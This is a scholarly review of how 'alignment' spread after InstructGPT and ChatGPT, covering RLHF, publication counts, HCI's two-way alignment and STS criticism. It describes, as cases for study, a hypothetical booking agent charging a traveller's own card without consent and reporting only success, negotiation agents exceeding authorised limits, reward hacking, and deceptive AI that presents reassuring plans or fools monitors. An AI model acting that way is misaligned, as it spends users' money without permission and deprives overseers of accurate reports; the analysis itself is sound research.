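In 2022 OpenAI, which makes the GPT language models, used "alignment" to name a way of training those models, and then released a chatbot trained that way to the public. Until then, scholars outside computer science had mostly come across the term in books and essays about future machines.

### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict the next word in text from the internet. A web page that begins with an exam question may continue with a second one, so a model that imitates web pages may reply to a question with another question. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) called the prediction objective "misaligned" because it differs from the aim of following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

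OpenAI's remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which earlier researchers had developed for simulated robots and Atari games and then applied to writing summaries. For its three-step training, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test that included recognising harmful text.

In the first, the contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts. They had made up some of the prompts themselves, and others came from customers trying out an earlier version of the model. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers.

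In the second step, the contractors compared answers instead of writing them. The model produced between four and nine answers to a prompt, and a contractor ranked them from best to worst. Ranking yields a lot of data for the effort, since four answers make six pairs and nine make 36. From rankings on 33,000 prompts, the researchers trained a separate reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. They adjusted it until the difference between two scores predicted the contractors' choices as well as possible:

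probability that a contractor prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. Only differences between scores matter, so the researchers could choose any zero point. They set it at the average score of the contractors' own demonstrations.

The third step was reinforcement learning. The language model answered prompts from a set of 31,000, the reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to favour answers with higher scores. No person rated the answers at this stage, so the language model could drift towards odd text that the reward model overrated, a problem known as reward hacking. To limit this, the researchers subtracted from the score a penalty that grew as the language model's wording departed from that of the model trained on demonstrations.

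OpenAI's researchers called the result InstructGPT. Contractors preferred its answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3. When answers should have drawn only on a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs when prompted to be respectful, but it did no better on tests of bias.

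### Whose preferences the model learned

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the definition of alignment had historically been "vague and confusing". They said their procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of particular people, mainly the contractors and the researchers who instructed them, rather than to broader "human values". The contractors often disagreed with each other, and any two of them made the same choice about 73% of the time.

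The contractors saw only the prompt, so they also had to guess what the customer wanted. When a user asked for something potentially harmful, they put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the first. This is some evidence that the model had learned more than the individual preferences of 40 people, though OpenAI recruited both groups through the same two firms.

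Like the click predictor on the news site, the reward model predicts a human reaction that stands in for what people really want. A contractor's considered ranking is better evidence than a click because the contractor has at least read the answer, but the contractor doesn't face the consequences of following the advice.

### From a research problem to a feature of a product

On 27 January 2022, some weeks before the paper appeared, OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default on its API, the service through which other firms' software uses its models. The announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), said this was the first time the company had applied its alignment research to its product. It described the aim as making the models "safer, more helpful, and more aligned".

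The phrase "more aligned" treats alignment as a matter of degree, so that one commercial model can be more aligned than another. OpenAI measured it by the share of comparisons that a model won. Training on customers' tasks made the models worse at some academic tests, which the researchers called an "alignment tax" and reduced by mixing in some of the original training text. OpenAI said the tax mattered commercially because developers are less likely to adopt an alignment technique that makes models worse at tasks people value.

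All this was progress in what Jha and colleagues call Task Reliability, but it did not solve Russell's problem of a very capable machine with a badly specified goal. OpenAI called the models "far from fully aligned or fully safe" and warned that a model trained to follow instructions may be easier to misuse. It also doubted that the average contractor's preference was always the right target, and suggested giving a minority group's preferences more weight for text that particularly affects that group.

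ChatGPT followed on 30 November. In the launch post, OpenAI (2022) called it a sibling of InstructGPT, trained by the same methods with small differences in the data. Contractors wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and ranked alternative replies written by the model. ChatGPT was free to use during what OpenAI called a research preview.

In the post's account of the method and its limitations, OpenAI described a mild alignment problem without using the word "alignment". It explained that ChatGPT was often too wordy, partly because the trainers had preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. Any user could now see this effect of training a system on raters' preferences.

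The two releases probably gave scholars in the four disciplines easier access to systems they could study. Before then, a sociologist or a business school researcher could not easily have studied how a laboratory's reward function went wrong. After November 2022, either could run an experiment with an RLHF-trained system or interview people who used one at work, and firms had to decide whether to let their staff use such systems. This is an inference from what the releases made possible, and publication counts are needed to tell whether scholars wrote more about alignment as a result.

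### What the counts cover

Nobody appears to have published a yearly count of papers on AI alignment in any of the four disciplines. Han and Nikou searched IS journals for "human value", and their review stopped at 2020. Existing counts mostly cover AI safety research as a whole and draw mostly on computer science.

The earliest of these counts, *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020), predates the events of 2022. Juric and colleagues searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for papers published from 1985 to 2019, and retrieved the data on 26 January 2020. They wrote separate queries for 11 topics, including value alignment and reward hacking, and refined each on Scopus until about 90% of a sample of the results were relevant. They found a significant increase in research since 2015. Most of the increase came from work on explaining models' decisions, while value alignment was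 a small topic that had grown suddenly "from relative obscurity".

The 90% figure measures how few irrelevant papers got in, but not how many relevant ones the queries missed. The queries were also broad. The journal with the most papers in the technical part of the sample was *Expert Systems with Applications*, and decision trees and fuzzy systems were among the most common keywords. Much of what Juric and colleagues counted therefore had little to do with the concerns of Russell or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

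CSET, a research centre on security and emerging technology at Georgetown University, searched by citations instead of keywords. It used a map of the scientific literature that groups publications by their citations, and looked for clusters on three topics. Robustness research studies systems that usually work but fail in certain circumstances, interpretability research studies what happens inside a model, and reward learning research studies how a system can learn what its objective should be. Reward learning is the closest of the three to alignment. Using citations avoids counting a paper only because it contains a keyword. But CSET restricted AI safety to technical research and left out legal, political and social work, so the map could not have shown most of the four disciplines taking up the term.

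CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) has since trained a model to identify AI safety articles under a very broad definition. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimated that there were about 30,000 such articles from 2017 to 2022. The next update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, estimated about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023, or roughly 2% of all AI research, and reported an especially big jump in 2023.

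The jump looks less unusual in percentage terms. ETO's *The state of global AI research* reports that AI safety research grew 315% from 2017 to 2022, and the later update gives 312% for 2018 to 2023. Because these growth rates are nearly the same, output must have risen by about the same percentage from 2022 to 2023 as from 2017 to 2018. This calculation is rough because ETO seems to revise its data. Its figures for 2018 to 2023 imply about 13,500 articles with American authors, but ETO's *AI safety* lists only 11,829 for 2019 to 2024, even though the total should have risen as American output grew.

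Two other counts give yearly figures. Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, searched Scopus for "AI safety" or "safe AI" in titles, abstracts and keywords, and analysed 608 publications from 1995 to 20 June 2025. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, covers every paper accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine learning conferences. A language model classified each paper from its title and abstract. The AI safety category centred on misalignment and the most advanced models, and papers on fairness or ordinary reliability went into other categories.

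| Year | Scopus publications on "AI safety" or "safe AI" | Safety papers at the three conferences | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 31 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 38 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 47 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 45 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 86 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 198 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 120 (to June) | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
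| 2026 | – | 999 (without NeurIPS) | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Both series have weaknesses. Azmi and colleagues say they selected the 608 "most cited" publications. If that means they left out less-cited work, they probably missed recent papers, which have had less time to collect citations, and the true rise would be steeper. The conference count omits workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, where much AI safety research appears, and the boundaries between its categories are unclear.

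Only 24 of the 608 publications in the Scopus study, about 4%, carried the database's label for business, management and accounting. (The study's own figure is 2%, because a publication can have several labels and the percentages are shares of all labels.) But the 608 exclude any management papers that discussed "alignment" without using the phrase "AI safety".

The *Keyword Index* of the Journal of Management Information Systems, a leading IS journal, lists one article under "AI alignment", a 2024 paper by Saffarizadeh, Keil and Maruping on trust in AI systems and in the companies that create them. One article cannot show a trend, and keywords depend on authors' habits. Under "AI trust", the index lists the same article and a 2026 one by Ghasemaghaei that has "Organizational-AI Misalignment" in its title. A search for the exact phrase "AI alignment" could easily miss the 2026 article.

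### Searching for an ambiguous word

Yearly counts of search results for "alignment" in the AIS eLibrary, which holds much of the IS literature, or the ACM Digital Library, which holds much of HCI, would mean little because the word has several other uses. In IS, many of the results would concern the fit between business strategy and computing. Biologists use the word for lining up two strands of DNA or two proteins to see where they match, and computer scientists use it for training a model to recognise that a caption belongs to a picture. Adding "AI" to the search would not remove the papers on matching text and images, since those are about AI too.

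McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, ran into this difficulty even with a narrower search. They searched Scopus for papers up to November 2023 that contained "value align*", "alignment problem*" or one of two related phrases, together with a term for AI. They excluded papers that mentioned protein sequences, genomes, time series or knowledge graphs, and kept only those that Scopus classed as computer science.

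McKinlay and colleagues' search returned 535 results. They kept 162 after reading the titles and abstracts, and 90 after checking the full texts, or about one in six of the original results. Some of the rejected papers used "values" to mean measurements, and others, from robotics, were about people and machines coordinating their movements. The yield was also low because they kept a paper only if it both discussed the challenge of alignment and gave some definition of it.

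A researcher who cannot read every search result can estimate how many are relevant by reading a random sample. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search of IS journals for one year returns 200 papers. The researcher reads 60 at random and finds that 15 are about AI alignment in the machine learning sense. That is a quarter of the sample, so about 50 of the 200 are probably relevant. With a sample this small, the true number could plausibly be from about 30 to 70.

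The researcher has to draw a new sample for each year, because the mixture changes. The table continues the invented example two years later.

| Invented figures | First year | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | 200 | 400 |
| Relevant papers in a sample of 60 | 15 | 30 |
| Estimated relevant papers | 50 | 200 |
| All AI papers in the discipline | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share about AI alignment | 5% | 10% |

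The estimated number of relevant papers quadrupled, but the discipline also published twice as many papers on AI of any kind, so interest in alignment relative to other AI topics doubled. The raw count also doubled, but only by coincidence. It understates the growth in relevant papers by a factor of two and does not adjust for the doubling of AI papers overall, and these two errors cancel out.

Growth on this scale is plausible for AI publishing. According to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), five leading AI conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. In management studies, *Artificial Intelligence in Management Studies (2021-2025)* (2025) found about 750 papers on AI in 2021, slightly fewer than 1,000 in 2022, and more than 2,000 at the peak in 2023–2024. The count for 2025 is below 500, most likely because the data were collected before the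 year ended.

Sampling removes irrelevant papers from a count, but it cannot add relevant ones that the search would miss, such as Baird and Maruping's article on delegating tasks to software. A fair comparison of the years before and after 2022 would need to include such work, because otherwise a change in vocabulary might look like a change in subject.

### A break, or only faster growth?

Juric and colleagues found that AI safety research picked up from 2015, and McKinlay and colleagues date the start of regular publishing on value alignment to about the same time, so 2022 is clearly the wrong starting point. Publication counts also changed little in 2022. The Scopus count fell by two, and the three conferences accepted 17 more safety papers than the year before. Small changes would be expected even if ChatGPT had a large effect, because it came out a month before the end of the year and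 papers take time to write and review.

The Scopus count rose from 38 in 2020 to 45 in 2022, and then to 198 in 2024. At the conferences, the number of safety papers grew almost eightfold between 2022 and 2024, while the number of all accepted papers did not quite double. The general growth of AI publishing therefore explains only a small part of the increase. ETO's broader estimate shows no comparable acceleration in percentage terms, but the update with a yearly comparison ends in 2023, before the steepest rise at the conferences.

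The evidence supports a break for AI safety research in machine learning, with a delay of one to two years. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because the counts cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of later models, new funding or the political attention of 2023. Some of the increase may also be relabelling, as with the cancer-gene grants that Fujimura studied. Researchers who would once have described their work as making models more useful may have begun to call it alignment.

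Most of the new machine learning papers on AI safety came from people outside the established AI safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the conferences had a connection to an organisation or funder that *How much of ML research is about AI safety* tracks. In 2026, only 150 of 954 did. The count probably misses some connections, but hardly enough to explain the difference.

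It is unknown whether the term spread at the same pace in information systems, HCI, STS and management research. The case for treating 2022 as a dividing year in these fields is based on changes in what "aligned" described and in what researchers could study. A year-by-year count of a sample of their literature could still show that interest grew gradually.

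## Human-computer interaction since 2023: alignment as a two-way process

A year after ChatGPT came out, five researchers then at Google gave "alignment" a meaning that interface designers could use. In *AI Alignment in the Design of Interactive AI*, Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023) started from the machine learning sense of the word and considered what a person needs from the interface to get the intended outcome. OpenAI had aligned InstructGPT before customers got it, but Terry and colleagues treated part of alignment as happening during use, when someone types a request, watches what happens and decides whether to accept the result.

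### Asking, steering and checking

HCI researchers have long described interaction as a cycle in which the user gives a system input, the system processes it, and the user judges the output. In a conventional program, the input is a command for a particular operation, such as sorting a column. A user of generative AI instead describes the desired result and leaves the choice of operations to the system. Terry and colleagues set an objective for each step of the cycle. Specification alignment means that the user can convey a goal and check that the system has interpreted it correctly. Process alignment means that the user can see and influence how the system does the task. Evaluation support helps the user judge whether the output meets the goal.

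Booking a flight can go wrong at any of these steps. *SPEAR*, a position paper by Long and Chilton (2026), extends the scheme to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on someone's behalf. In its example, a traveller in New York asks for an "affordable and convenient" flight to a conference near Washington. Both adjectives are vague, so the agent could reply with a proposal, such as a flight from LaGuardia for under $400 that leaves between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. The traveller could then answer that JFK is fine if it saves at least $100. Terry and colleagues distinguish the outcome, here a booked flight, from the constraints on it, such as the price and the hours. They also distinguish understanding from performance, since an agent can interpret a request perfectly and still carry it out badly.

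In another version, the agent finds a suitable flight but discovers that the company's payment account has expired. It charges the traveller's own saved card and reports only that the flight is booked. The traveller has the right flight but never agreed to pay for it. Terry and colleagues use "means alignment" for agreement on methods, including their cost, safety and ethics, and "control alignment" for the user's ability to change individual steps.

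At the last step, Long and Chilton prefer a message that includes the price ($350), the arrival time (12:30 p.m.), a note that this is half an hour after the traveller's deadline, and an offer to look for an earlier flight. A message that only confirms the flight does not help the traveller judge whether it is suitable. Terry and colleagues consider an output easier to verify than to comprehend. For example, someone who asks an AI for an app can verify that it runs but may not comprehend the hundreds of lines of code behind it.

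In 2023, Terry and colleagues wrote that evaluation support, unlike the other two objectives, did not concern aligning the AI. In a later version of the paper they renamed it "evaluation alignment", a name Long and Chilton also use. By then "alignment" included both how a system behaves and the help a person gets in judging it.

### Older ideas under a new name

Most of this has a long history in HCI. The scheme extends Norman's gulfs of execution and evaluation, to which Terry and colleagues added a Process Gulf, the difference between how a person and an AI would do the same job. For example, an image generator gradually turns random noise into a picture. Painters don't work that way, so their skills are of little help in steering it.

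One way to bridge this gulf is a "surrogate process", a simpler procedure that leads to much the same result. In one programming system that Terry and colleagues describe, the AI writes code and then derives an outline of it in pseudocode, which is closer to ordinary language. The user edits the outline, and the system regenerates the code. The outline may lose some detail, and the steps it describes need not be the ones the model followed.

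Terry and colleagues also fitted earlier design advice into the scheme. In 1999 Eric Horvitz recommended that automated assistants use dialogue to resolve important uncertainties. In 2019 Saleema Amershi and colleagues published 18 guidelines for AI products, which included making clear what a system can do and how well. In *Designing Human-Agent Collaborations*, Cila (2022) used the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of shared activity to study how designers could make agents good partners. Long and Chilton say that HCI has worked on these questions for decades under other names, and that only the scale, opacity, agency and adaptivity of current systems are new. A count of HCI papers on "alignment" would therefore exaggerate how much the field's subject has changed.

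The field did gain some techniques from AI safety research. Safety researchers had proposed training models through debate, and training assistants to help people evaluate a long output one part at a time, for example by summarizing each character's story in a novel. They meant these methods for the people whose judgements train a model, but Terry and colleagues saw that they could also help ordinary users check an answer.

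They wanted users to be able to check the system's plan before it took a costly, dangerous or irreversible action, but not to have to settle everything in advance. A programmer can easily ignore a bad code suggestion, so discussing it beforehand would waste time.

### What ten people wanted from a sales agent

In *Designing for Human-Agent Alignment*, Goyal, Chang and Terry (2024) asked potential users what they would need to agree on with an agent. The researchers prompted language models to play the buyer and the seller of a used Nikon camera, gave each side rules about price and shipping, and ran more than 30 negotiations. They saw six common types of failure. For instance, the seller's agent haggled poorly, accepted slightly less than the minimum price, or agreed to a phone call that nobody had authorised.

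Ten employees of a US technology company then read a transcript of each failure and said aloud what they thought of the agent's behaviour and what it should have done. All of them had been dissatisfied with a negotiation in an online marketplace. Goyal and colleagues grouped the comments into six dimensions of alignment:

| Dimension | What the person and the agent must agree on | Example from the interviews |
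|---|---|---|
| Knowledge schema | What the agent needs to know before it starts | Scratches, the warranty, whether the meeting place is near the subway |
| Autonomy and agency | What it may decide alone | Taking an offer just below the minimum price |
| Operations and training | Which strategy it follows | Lowering the price gradually if there is no hurry |
| Reputation | How it represents the seller | Not being rude, slow or unable to keep a promise |
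| Ethics | What counts as fair conduct | Telling buyers that they are dealing with a bot |
| Human engagement | When it contacts the seller, and with what information | A summary of the best offers so far |

The participants often disagreed about what the agent should do, and no default would suit all of them, or even one person in every task. One called a sale below the minimum price unacceptable, while another was satisfied with it. Most thought the agent should disclose that it was a bot, but two feared that buyers would then look for its weaknesses. One participant would let an agent sell a camera with little supervision but would want to be involved in every conversation about a house.

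All ten found it hard to anticipate what might happen in a negotiation, so they could not have written complete instructions. This is the incomplete contract that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe, seen from the principal's side. To fill the gaps, Goyal and colleagues propose that the agent simulate negotiations, work out what might go wrong, and ask the user questions or suggest default settings before it starts negotiating.

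The study is better at finding kinds of disagreement than at showing how common each one is. The participants were few, worked for one company, read only about failures, and had no money at stake.

### Four hundred papers in two directions

In June 2024, 24 researchers, including Terry, proposed a much wider meaning of alignment. In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) objected that machine learning researchers and philosophers often treated alignment as static and one-way, with AI adapting to people who stayed the same. To support an alternative, they reviewed research in HCI, machine learning and natural language processing.

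The review began with 34,213 papers from January 2019 to January 2024, nearly all from leading conferences in the three fields. A keyword search of titles and abstracts left 2,136. The final set included 411 that could help answer at least one of six questions, such as which values researchers had aligned AI models with, or how designers help people collaborate with AI. The review excluded studies without interaction between people and AI, most research on images, speech and robots, and work on unrelated kinds of alignment, such as matching texts across languages.

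The keyword search would be hard to repeat. Shen and colleagues say that they kept papers with at least one word from a list that includes "model", "algorithm", "user" and "evaluate". But only 6% of the papers passed, and far more than 6% of papers at AI conferences must contain one of those words. The search presumably required some combination of terms.

Shen and colleagues also did not require a paper to use the term "alignment", so studies of whether people trust an AI's advice or understand its explanations could qualify. McKinlay and colleagues, by contrast, required some definition of alignment and kept only 90 papers. The figure of 411 therefore indicates how much research Shen and colleagues consider relevant to alignment, but it is weak evidence of how many researchers had adopted the term.

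At least two members of the team coded each paper. Shen read the abstract and introduction of all 411, and 12 others each took a share, with HCI specialists and machine learning specialists working in separate groups. Once the framework was ready, two coders marked which of its topics each paper covered, and agreed 78% of the time. That figure is not corrected for chance agreement. If two coders each ticked a topic for one paper in ten at random, they would still agree on 82% of the papers (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The review's conclusions about which topics researchers have neglected are therefore less secure than the 78% figure makes them appear.

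Shen and colleagues found that researchers in machine learning and language processing rely mainly on ratings, rankings and written comments, which they turn into training data. HCI researchers also work with sketches, locations and other signals, which they analyse to understand how people behave, but they seldom study ratings and rankings, the formats on which RLHF depends. Machine learning researchers mostly gather feedback earlier, to train a model, whereas HCI researchers observe people using one. For example, a traveller might circle a neighbourhood on a map to show where to look for a hotel. An HCI researcher could study that gesture as a way of expressing a wish, but a contractor who ranks two written answers cannot express one that way.

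The framework divides research by who adapts to whom. "Aligning AI to humans" covers choosing values, expressing them and building them into a system, which includes RLHF and most of what machine learning researchers mean by alignment. "Aligning humans to AI" covers how people learn to understand, criticise and work with AI, and how they and their societies change in response. This half includes AI literacy courses, explanations of a model's decisions, audits, AI tutors, effects on employment, and regulation. IS researchers had already come to see business-IT alignment as two-way.

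The framework also changed the target of alignment from the goals of a single user, which Terry and colleagues had written about, to human values. Shen and colleagues followed the philosopher Iason Gabriel in preferring values to instructions, intentions or preferences, and defined an aligned AI as one that does what people morally ought to do, as individuals or society see it. They compared the values in the 411 papers with a psychologist's list of basic human values. Many papers dealt with accuracy, helpfulness or fairness, but none examined loyalty or protecting the environment.

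*Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, a new version of the preprint by 21 of its 24 authors, appeared at NeurIPS in 2025. The preprint mainly clarified terms and organised a literature, while the position paper urges the research community to define "alignment" explicitly and to take account of both directions of the relationship. Its abstract also refers to aligning humans "with" AI, whereas the preprint's abstract uses "to". Unlike "with", "to" implies that the AI sets a standard for people to meet. The new abstract still describes this direction as supporting people's adaptation to AI, so the change of preposition does little to settle whether AI sets the standard.

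### Meetings, and the problem of measurement

The same group took the idea to conferences in 2025. In April it held a discussion session at CHI, the main HCI conference. *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025), the session's abstract, repeats the complaint that alignment research is static and centred on the AI. There was also a workshop at ICLR and a NeurIPS tutorial on human-AI alignment.

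The group planned a three-hour workshop for CHI in Barcelona in April 2026, with a keynote speaker from OpenAI. In their proposal, *Human-AI Interaction Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) say that HCI had been "notably absent" from the growing number of alignment workshops at AI conferences. They report more than 100 submissions to the ICLR workshop and more than 100 people at the earlier CHI session, which filled the room. The organisers gave these figures to support their request for a larger event. The figures show interest in the topic, but not that HCI researchers in general had accepted the new definition.

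How to measure two-way alignment was still an open question on the 2026 workshop's agenda. Among the many measures available to HCI researchers, Shen and colleagues list how well a person and an AI perform together compared with the person alone, mental workload, satisfaction, trust, and large opinion surveys. These measures can conflict. For example, a traveller may be happier with an agent that asks fewer questions but end up on worse flights. Long and Chilton want long-term studies to see which arrangements become routine and whether users can still revise their earlier choices.

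### Who has to adapt?

Much of what Shen and colleagues call "aligning humans to AI" is either learning to use a tool, which is not usually called alignment, or a way to resist a bad system. Someone who has learned to recognise biased answers, or who audits a system already in use, can demand that the developers change the system. The framework's stated purpose is to give people more agency, including the ability to identify and stop risky AI behaviour.

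Other parts of it are harder to defend. Shen and colleagues put efforts to "re-calibrate societal acceptance, and manage potential backlash" in the same category as regulation, yet a backlash may be good evidence that a system should change. They also recommend that people match their confidence in a misaligned AI to its record. This is sensible advice for a user who cannot alter the system, but it does not improve the system.

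How much users have to adapt depends partly on the quality of the system. In tests of AI agents that help run buildings, *OptAgent* (2026) found that vague or overloaded requests led to early planning errors, which spread through the later steps. The problem was worse with small models on limited hardware. The paper concludes that alignment is a process of "co-adaptation", and gives the six dimensions from the camera study as examples. In this process, users learn to state their goals clearly and agents learn to ask for what is missing. But if a stronger model handles vague requests better, some of what users learn only makes up for a weak model.

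In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) consider a user who specifies a goal while holding mistaken beliefs about the agent. They make the system responsible for accounting for those mistakes. Their algorithm interacts with the user to find out what the user really wants, so nobody has to correct the user's beliefs first.

Long and Chilton take a position between the two. To the three parts of the earlier scheme they add adaptation, which concerns what an agent should carry over from one task to the next, and recalibration, or how users change their trust, expectations and habits. They judge human adaptation by whether users' expectations match what the system can do, and do not count it as alignment in itself. A traveller who comes to believe that the agent will remember the $100 rule about airports, when it cannot reliably do so, has adapted to the agent and is worse off for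 it. Long and Chilton also do not assume that more trust or less checking is an improvement.

Their standard rules out false confidence, but it does not determine whether the system or its users should change. Suppose an agent books 90 out of 100 trips correctly and its users expect 90. An update lowers the figure to 80, and after some unpleasant surprises the users learn to expect 80, so their expectations are accurate again even though the service is worse.

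One of Long and Chilton's own examples has the same structure. A traveller lets the agent use a personal card once because the company account is unavailable, then keeps accepting the card when the agent suggests it again. As a result, the traveller regularly advances money to the employer. The traveller knows exactly what the agent will do, so there is no false belief to correct. Long and Chilton would instead change the system so that the agent asks whether to switch back once the company account works.

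Agents can also influence what people want. *Agentic Web* (2025), a survey of AI agents that act for people online, notes that users often lack fully formed, stable preferences, and recommends that agents help users construct and refine them. The agents that Goyal and colleagues envision would do some of this by choosing which questions to ask and which defaults to offer. If an agent has helped to form a user's wish, fulfilling that wish is weaker evidence that the agent served the user well.

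"Aligning humans to AI" is a workable name for a field of study but a poor measure of success, because the gap between a person and a system closes just as fully when the person gives up.

### Bystanders and hidden goals

Terry and colleagues define AI alignment broadly enough to include harm to other people and to society, but they limit their scheme to one user and one AI. The scheme accounts for bystanders only if the user considers them, for instance by telling a programming assistant to credit any code it copies. They present this limit as a choice of scope and acknowledge that others have a stake. The later version of their paper discusses groups, but only groups of people who all use the AI together.

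The camera study shows that this leaves out other people the agent affects, in this case the buyers. Goyal and colleagues use "ethics alignment" to mean that the agent fits the user's own beliefs and values. Two participants preferred secrecy, so by their standard an agent that hides from buyers that it is a bot is well aligned, and the deceived buyers have no say. Some participants did consider the buyers. One wondered whether an agent should avoid people with low ratings, then noted that some people receive worse ratings because of their identity. But all ten were imagining themselves as the seller. Value sensitive design, an existing HCI method, would have treated buyers as stakeholders and asked them too.

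Shen and colleagues use "humans" to mean both users and people who never use AI but may be affected by it, and they list discrimination and job losses among AI's effects. Their definition is therefore close to what Jha and colleagues call Social Judiciousness, whereas a scheme centred on the user is closer to Task Reliability. Because people hold conflicting values, Shen and colleagues suggest democratic procedures for reaching collective agreements, but they leave the design of those procedures to future research.

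Systems that pursue hidden goals are harder for HCI to address because its methods depend on what users can see. Terry and colleagues explicitly exclude AI safety, deceptive AI and the exploitation of loopholes in a specification from their scope. The agent that charged the wrong card had no hidden goal and only left a fact out of its report, yet the traveller did not notice. A system that meant to deceive could present a reassuring plan and a summary written to pass inspection. In the later version of their paper, Terry and colleagues accept that users may be unable, even in theory, to verify and understand everything a sufficiently advanced AI produces.

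Shen and colleagues address the problem directly, but only as future work. They cite the hypothesis that advanced AI systems will seek power, and warn that such systems may mislead people on purpose. They propose reliable ways to halt or redirect an AI, practice exercises for its human supervisors, and checks of its statements against its internal activity, similar to a polygraph test. Their review offers little help with these checks because it covered models' outputs and excluded their internal representations. They also propose automated monitors that learn how an AI normally behaves and raise an alarm when it deviates. Such a monitor could catch a system that changes after release, but it would miss one that had misbehaved from the start, because it would have learned the misbehaviour as normal.

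## Science and technology studies since 2023: alignment as an object of criticism and study

HCI researchers redefined alignment so that they could work towards it, while scholars in science and technology studies (STS), and critics close to them, mostly examined the term itself. They asked who decides what an AI system should be aligned with, and what a company gains by calling its product aligned.

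Only some of these critics work in STS, including the anthropologists Lucy Suchman and Dawn Nafus and the sociologist Alondra Nelson. Nelson's co-author Seth Lazar is a philosopher, and Jessica Dai is a computer scientist. Shazeda Ahmed, who studied AI safety researchers as a community, has a doctorate from a school of information.

*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) traces AI ethics research partly to STS. Alignment research has roots in mid-twentieth-century control theory, and many of its current researchers belong to a community that wants to prevent existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. In many cases, ethics and alignment researchers had hardly interacted.

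### Safety on whose terms?

In *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) objected to how companies and governments were setting research priorities. Large AI companies said they were investing in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. The British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on the most capable models. Nelson had first-hand knowledge of such decisions as a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

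Lazar and Nelson start from the premise that an AI system's risks depend on the wider social system around it, as Lazar's research group explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*. They conclude that the prevailing technical safety agenda cannot answer the critical questions, and that only a sociotechnical approach can limit the dangers. At a news site, for example, engineers might find a better objective than clicks, but a publisher that depends on advertising could refuse to use it.

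The word "only" overstates the conclusion. According to Valenzuela and Harding's report, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024), Lazar called for deep technical work together with an equally good understanding of incentives and power at a Stanford workshop in November 2023. A sociotechnical approach in this sense must include technical work, because even a well-run public agency with no profit motive could lose control of a system that hid its objective.

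Several safety researchers agreed with much of this. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, Critch (2024) argued on the AI Alignment Forum that no research field, including technical alignment, is certain to help humanity, though researchers would like to find one so that they need not worry about corporate ethics or geopolitics. In *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, Curtis, Iyer and colleagues (2025), including the safety researchers Victoria Krakovna and David Krueger, cited Lazar and Nelson and proposed shared research topics.

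The criticism can also change technical methods. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues (2025), in *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, point to reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a newer technique in which evaluators, unlike OpenAI's contractors, experience the later outcomes of an exchange before they judge it. They want people to negotiate safety criteria where a system is used, and to assess organisations as well as models.

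According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), AI safety research has since broadened in response to such critiques, and now includes technical work on governance and methods from safety engineering. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a similarly broad definition, under which a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Research on biased hiring software would then qualify as fully as research on AI takeover. But adopting a broad definition does not by itself change which research gets funding or attention. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) examined 281 papers on language technology that dealt with alignment and social norms, and found that they concentrated on technical matters and safety constraints. Few considered whether a system fits the values of a whole population.

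### Alignment as product development

Dai was more suspicious of the companies. In *The Artificiality of Alignment*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, Dai started from Paul Christiano's definition of "intent alignment", which means that the AI is trying to do what a person wants it to do. This definition makes the problem easier to work on, but it assumes that the person's intent is known, clear and uncontested. It also leaves open who the person is. Dai answered that, in practice, OpenAI and Anthropic, which both had products to sell, decided what the most powerful models were for.

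The companies' methods suited that purpose. They trained models to give answers that human or AI raters judged helpful, harmless and honest. Dai considered these reasonable qualities in a chatbot and compared the method to a marketing focus group. Values that make a product useful are easier to specify than values that would prevent a catastrophe, and averaging raters' judgements is easier than dealing with their disagreements. Dai therefore concluded that alignment work often becomes "product development in disguise".

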